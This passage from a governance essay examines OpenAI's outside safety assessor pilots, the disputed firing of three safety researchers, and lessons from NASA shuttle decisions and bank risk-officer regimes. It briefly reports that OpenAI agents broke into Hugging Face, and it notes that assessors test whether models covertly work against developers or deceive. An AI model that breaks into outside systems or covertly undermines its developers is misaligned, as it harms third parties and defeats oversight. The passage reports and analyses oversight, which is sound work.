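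Four days later OpenAI published principles by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would check the evidence behind OpenAI's safety cases and whether staff had followed the conditions in them. The second check is valuable because a company can write a sound safety case and then ignore it. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable for a security hole. But they could also ask for redactions, which can remove the evidence a reader needs to judge a finding.

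At the end of September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Two OpenAI leaders had now made promises on the same subject, and Brockman's was much easier to keep.

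### The dismissals

About two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

On 8 October they published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni, they wrote, had worked "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", understood that senior people supported him, and removed sensitive details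 before sharing material. Wang had been given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told Huo that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The same leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping Altman's promise on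 evaluators.

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI said at the time. In its comments for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

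The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, the letter does not name the directors or executives said to have supported Balesni, and METR declined to comment. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have clear general rules about confidential information but no settled rule on what employees may tell an investigator it has invited in. The written policies from that summer and Balesni's messages with senior colleagues would be better evidence than either side's statements.

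Even by the researchers' account, Balesni had no more than an understanding that senior people approved. That protects an employee only while those people are willing to confirm it. If OpenAI wants auditors to learn anything from its staff, someone needs the authority to approve those conversations, preferably in writing. The letter asked for something similar, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups.

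### Four pilots

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much more limited access. OpenAI has not ended that work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
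|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
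| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |

Depending on the assignment, OpenAI will give the assessors access to partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and let them talk to the engineers responsible. Outsiders normally do not get much of this access. Ahmad described it as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

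Outside assessors still have far less access than OpenAI employees. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff participate and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

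Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This at least gives employees a clear rule, which the dismissed researchers had wanted. But an employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to contact Apollo if OpenAI must be told first, especially after the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

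OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits on its reporting as an essential part of the deal.

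A more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI keeps for internal use. A research prototype of that kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so directors can still learn about such models.

Some of OpenAI's caution is easy to defend, since internal messages contain personnel matters, customers' secrets and, because the company is preparing to sell shares, information that could move their price. But OpenAI trusts its own employees with such material under confidentiality rules, and it could hold evaluators to similar rules. Anthropic has reportedly given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, so the arrangement that Altman promised to match seems feasible.

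Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. His conclusion seems right, since by early December 2026 OpenAI had largely done what Brockman signed up to but had only begun what Altman promised. It has not clearly broken Altman's promise, because he never gave a date. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

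The pilots could have fallen short of the promise even if everyone acted in good faith. Suppose employee-like access needs five separate permissions, for models, records, messages, staff and publication, and a different manager controls each. If each manager independently has an 80% chance of agreeing in full, the evaluator has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of getting all five. Every manager may have a sensible reason for caution, but the evaluator would still usually get less than the chief executive offered. He can order the managers to agree, but only if he hears about the refusals and cares enough to deal with them.

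### An owner, a budget, a deadline and a complainant

Someone has to be responsible for a promise and have the authority to make the managers it depends on deliver. Leike and Sutskever were responsible for the research but did not control the processors. Ahmad leads the work with assessors, but OpenAI has not said whether she can overrule a refusal by the security team or the lawyers. If she can't, Altman would have to settle such disputes himself or name someone who can.

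The owner also needs a budget in units that other people can check. Outsiders cannot audit a percentage of an unpublished total. OpenAI could instead have promised the Superalignment researchers a stated number of processor hours each quarter. For evaluators, the budget includes the time of OpenAI's engineers, because even with access they will learn slowly if nobody is free to explain the systems.

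If OpenAI had pledged a set amount of computing power each quarter, it would have had a deadline every three months. Instead, the announcement gave the company four years to deliver, and both leaders of the Superalignment team left within a year of it. Early deadlines matter because the people who remember what a pledge was meant to cover may leave before the final deadline. Altman could still set a date for giving evaluators employee-like access, even if it has to be later than they would like.

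Finally, someone must have the right to complain to a person other than the one who failed to deliver. Leike's team could ask the leaders who had refused it to reconsider, and after that he could resign and complain in public. The assessors are better placed, because Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, so a refusal will at least embarrass the company. The committee has not said whether it would order OpenAI to open particular records to an assessor.

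A leader who had to settle all this before speaking would probably promise less, and more slowly. But Altman's quick reply in September put public pressure on his own company, and the pilots might have been smaller without it. The details could reasonably have come a few weeks later, and OpenAI had a chance to supply them in its principles of 22 September.

OpenAI could still write the evaluators' access into the safety framework that it must follow under California's SB 53. It would then risk a penalty if it withheld that access, at least until it amended the framework.

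## What has made sign-off bind in spaceflight and banking

Spaceflight and banking have used formal sign-off for decades, and both have had disasters in which it failed. Investigators could often compel documents and question managers under oath, whereas much of the evidence about AI companies comes from leaks and lawsuits.

### The night before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters.

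The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) described four levels of review that NASA already required before a launch. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and three levels of NASA managers then reviewed the launch, ending with the head of space flight. Thiokol, one of the contractors, signed its certificate on 9 January without mentioning the O-rings, and nobody at the higher levels raised them.

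On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the next morning would be below freezing. On a call with NASA that evening, when the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), they advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the lowest temperature on any earlier flight, and gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but said he would not launch against it.

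At that point Thiokol had something close to a veto, and NASA was respecting it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. Kilminster went back on the line, recommended launching, and confirmed the recommendation in a signed fax.

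Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Normally a contractor had to show that it was ready. Boisjoly could not quantify his concerns, and some seals had survived earlier flights, so the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail this time. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 instead put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to launch with the ordinary safeguards.

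Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise, so within Thiokol this was probably a legitimate override. But the people at NASA with the final say never heard about it. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to pass the matter up. Late that night Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme's manager about bad weather for the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the seals. The launch director later testified that NASA would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. He said this with hindsight, but he should have had the chance to decide.

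The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's veto failed because the company depended on the organisation it was supposed to stop. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is in a similar position.

### Misconduct or mistake

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct because the commission had described managers under pressure who knowingly broke rules. She spent years on the records, and when she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures, she found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

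Vaughan calls the process behind the Challenger disaster the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damaged seals after a flight, made a repair, and saw the next shuttle return safely, so damage that would have alarmed everyone at the start came to seem ordinary. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk because the repairs seemed to work.

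Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy said that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, so he had no limit to waive and no duty to report upwards. The programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, found that the booster managers had not classed the seal damage as an anomaly, which kept it out of the log he would have reviewed. The commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a flight risk, which is close to Vaughan's account.

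Her explanation fits the night of the call less well. The managers on the call had heard explicit advice not to launch, and Aldrich testified that NASA's requirements obliged them to report critical problems to him. They may have thought that this one was not critical. But when a contractor's engineers have just recommended against a launch, someone under less pressure to keep to the schedule should decide whether their concern is critical.

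The two explanations lead to different remedies. If managers knowingly took a forbidden risk, the threat of punishment might have stopped them. If they thought they were following the rules, NASA needed somebody outside the programme to tell them that their idea of what was normal had shifted.

### Taking waivers away from the programme

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing at launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for every waiver of them.

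Spaceflight Now reproduced the list of powers the board had in mind. Three of them match failures before the Challenger launch closely.

| Power of the technical authority | What happened before Challenger |
|---|---|
| Grant all waivers of technical standards | Mulloy imposed a launch constraint over seal damage, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The booster managers did not log seal damage as one |
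| Verify independently that the shuttle is ready | Several inches of readiness papers did not mention the seals |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and to give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. It had in mind a NASA reliability and quality office from the early 1960s, whose money came from the human spaceflight programme it was checking. By 1963, the board noted, the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted a board member, Stephen Turcotte, on the principle: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also asked NASA to report its progress to Congress every year, so that the reform would not fade once the shuttle was flying again.

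NASA placed the authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. A task group that checked NASA's response decided that this met the intent of the recommendation, according to SpaceRef. NASA later spread the role across its engineering, safety and medical staff, and it still has technical authorities.

In June 2006, under the new arrangement, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. He argued that foam damage would endanger the shuttle more than the crew, who could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely in July.

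So the technical authority did not bind the administrator, but it made sure that he knew what his experts thought and had to answer for his decision. That is much better than what happened in 1986. The safe flight is weak evidence that he was right, since Challenger had also returned safely nine times before it was lost.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. Several thrusters failed on the approach. NASA and Boeing sent the capsule home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule nine months after their launch (Michigan Public, 2026).

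NASA published a 311-page report on Starliner's crewed flight in February 2026. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns", according to the agency's announcement (reproduced by NASA Watch, 2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware (Scientific American). He also said Starliner should not have flown with a crew when it did. The investigators found weaknesses in NASA's own oversight model (KQ2). Boeing replied that the report would reinforce its efforts to improve the capsule (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

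NASA had technical authorities throughout this period, but it still put two people on Boeing's Starliner, which NASA's administrator now says was not ready. An independent reviewer can act only on what it learns, and Boeing knew the craft best because it designed and owned it. AI companies' outside evaluators face the same difficulty.

NASA also took about twenty months to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. An earlier decision would have been more useful to anyone planning the next flight. Still, NASA applied the label even though nobody was hurt, because the crew had lost control of the craft's movement for a time. Few AI companies grade their near misses so severely.

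### Risk officers in banks

Two case histories and a near miss cannot show how much an independent reviewer usually helps. Banks allow a better test because there are many of them, they organise risk management in different ways from one another, and they all went through the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each bank every year on six features:

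- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six statistically into one index. They measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. The typical figure was 4.7%.

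Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same increase was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk, depending on the method. The 13% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years. A reduction of that size would bring the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but would not save a bank from a crisis.

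By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished a careful bank from a reckless one. The researchers considered the possibility that banks appoint risk officers to please their supervisors and leave the power with the traders. Their index uses pay and rank to estimate a risk officer's power, but these are rough measures, since a well-paid officer may still be overruled every time.

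Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' risk officers reported to. They had basic data on 372 American banks, and reporting lines for 85. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the shares of banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than those of otherwise similar banks, while the shares of banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Merely having a risk officer among the top executives made no significant difference.

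This is weaker support for a direct line to the board than it appears, because so few banks are involved. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could account for much of the result. The gap of about 50 points is also too large to attribute to reporting lines alone, given that the average bank in the smaller sample lost 26%.

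### Why careful banks may look well governed

The larger problem with both studies is that banks choose their own risk officers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 banks are cautious and lose 20% in a crisis, and 50 are bold and lose 40%. Risk officers make no difference to anything. But 40 of the cautious banks appoint a powerful one, and only 10 of the bold banks do. The average loss among banks with powerful risk officers is then

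(40 × 20% + 10 × 40%) / 50 = 24%,

while for the other banks it is 36%. A researcher would find a gap of 12 points and might credit the risk officers, who did nothing.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that this problem is real. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Some banks seem to have a bolder culture that persists even after a bad experience.

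They tried to address this by predicting each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own appetite for risk should not affect what its peers did. The link with lower tail risk remained, and they concluded that a change in banks' appetite for risk could not explain all of it. That is reasonable, though banks of similar size also share regulators and lines of business, which may affect risk in other ways. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test and acknowledged that they could not find a valid way to rule out the problem.

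Changes that regulators force on banks are more informative, because they depend less on the bank's character. *Risk governance*, a later study, looked at American banks that adopted board-level limits on risk after regulators intervened, and found that their performance improved. But regulators tend to intervene when things have gone badly, and some of those banks would have recovered anyway.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a powerful, independent risk officer helps a bank somewhat. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, because tail risk measures shareholders' losses and not harm to outsiders.

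### Making one person answer

After the 2008 financial crisis, British politicians were angry that senior bankers had escaped punishment. Responsibility at the big banks was so widely shared that regulators could rarely show that any one executive had been in charge of what went wrong. In 2013 Parliament passed the law behind the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

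The regime requires anyone taking a senior post, including that of chief executive, to get regulators' approval first. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they answer for. The firm must also keep a map of how these statements fit together, so that gaps and overlaps are visible before anything goes wrong. The map serves some of the same purposes as a RACI chart, but the chief executive cannot quietly change it because the regulators hold copies.

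If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the post could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Penalties include fines, which the employer is not allowed to pay, and bans from the industry. A separate criminal offence, for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison, though nobody seems to have been prosecuted for it.

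Regulators have used the regime to fine individual executives. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. Staley kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. The move left many customers without access to their accounts.

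Abarca's case resembles a bad model release. A launch date was approaching, a supplier said it was ready, and the responsible executive accepted this too easily. Abarca had not hidden anything or overruled anybody. The duty to take reasonable steps also covers people who fail to ask questions, which partly answers the worry that punishment cannot deter those who think they are following the rules.

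There have been few such cases in ten years. This could mean that bankers now behave well, or that they have little to fear. In the earlier example of a chief executive tempted to override a hold, a penalty of 2 was enough to preserve the rule. A fine of 20 has the same effect if the chance of paying it is 10%, but at 1% the expected penalty is only 0.2. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. Real executives probably also fear the investigation itself, which can last for years and end a career even without a fine.

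There is little direct evidence on behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual conduct, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The change in managers' habits may be more persuasive evidence. They began documenting their decisions and asking more questions about the areas they were responsible for, though some of this is self-protection and adds paperwork without making anyone safer.

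In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes to the regime, aiming eventually to halve its burden. The proposals included requiring advance approval for fewer posts and less frequent updates to the paperwork. They kept the principle that a named person answers for each part of the business.

### Bringing these devices into AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has given the most detailed account of how AI companies could borrow from banks. His paper *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* applies a standard model of risk management. The first line, such as research and product teams, creates the risk and is responsible for managing it. The second line, such as a risk officer or a compliance team, advises and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board.

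In a later paper, Schuett argued that AI companies need an internal audit team independent of senior management. The team would tell directors whether the company's reviews happen as described, and staff could bring it concerns, but it would not approve releases. At OpenAI in 2022, an auditor could have checked Altman's statement about the GPT-4 enhancements against the safety board's records.

Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem may be the hardest to fix, because few people understand both auditing and the training of frontier models, and AI companies can pay them more to build models. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI do some of an auditor's work, but OpenAI decides how long they stay.

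An AI company's equivalent of NASA's technical authority would decide which models a safety framework covers, grant any exceptions, and judge whether strange behaviour in a test is an incident. OpenAI made all three kinds of decision itself, about GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The company's board could fund such an office directly and forbid executives with launch targets from setting its budget or its staff's pay.

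Personal accountability has made less progress. New York dropped its plan to make AI companies designate responsible senior staff, and existing AI safety laws penalise only companies. A statute could require each developer to name, in a filing, the people responsible for internal testing, release and security, and let a regulator fine them if they fail to take reasonable steps. Under such a law, OpenAI could hardly have left it unclear after the Hugging Face incident who had approved the restart on 7 July.

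### Where the comparison fails

"Reasonable steps" has a usable meaning in banking because regulators, courts and banks have spent decades working out what a competent manager does. Banks also share standard measures of capital and loss. AI companies write their own danger thresholds, revise them several times a year, and disagree about how to test for them, so a chief executive accused of acting unreasonably could find a respected expert to defend almost any launch. The European Code of Practice may slowly create a common standard.

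This difference is easy to overstate, though. Boisjoly had no agreed measure for a cold seal either, and he could not give NASA the numbers it asked for. Spaceflight programs responded by deciding in advance who must prove what, and an AI company can do that while the science is still poor.

Licensing is a deeper difference between banking and frontier AI. A British bank cannot operate without permission, and its chief executive cannot take the job until regulators agree. Regulators can also ban a person, and the bank must comply or lose its business. In the United States, nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, so a regulator has no approval to withhold from an executive. Fines alone would be a weak substitute for licensing when the executive is as rich as Musk.

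Ownership also affects whether sign-off binds, because a risk officer who reports to the board gains little if the board cannot remove the chief executive. The president can dismiss NASA's administrator, who also has to explain accidents to Congress. Most bank chief executives are employees whom a board can replace. Some AI companies have founders with large stakes, special voting rights, or staff who would leave with them.

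Finally, a shuttle launch was a single event with a countdown, so everyone knew when the last chance to object would come. AI developers change a model's instructions in minutes and run risky tests every day. A technical authority that had to approve each of these would soon approve them without reading them, much as NASA's managers approved a stack of paper several inches thick that never mentioned the seals. It would have to approve kinds of activity in advance, set limits on them, and spend its time on the cases that exceed those limits.
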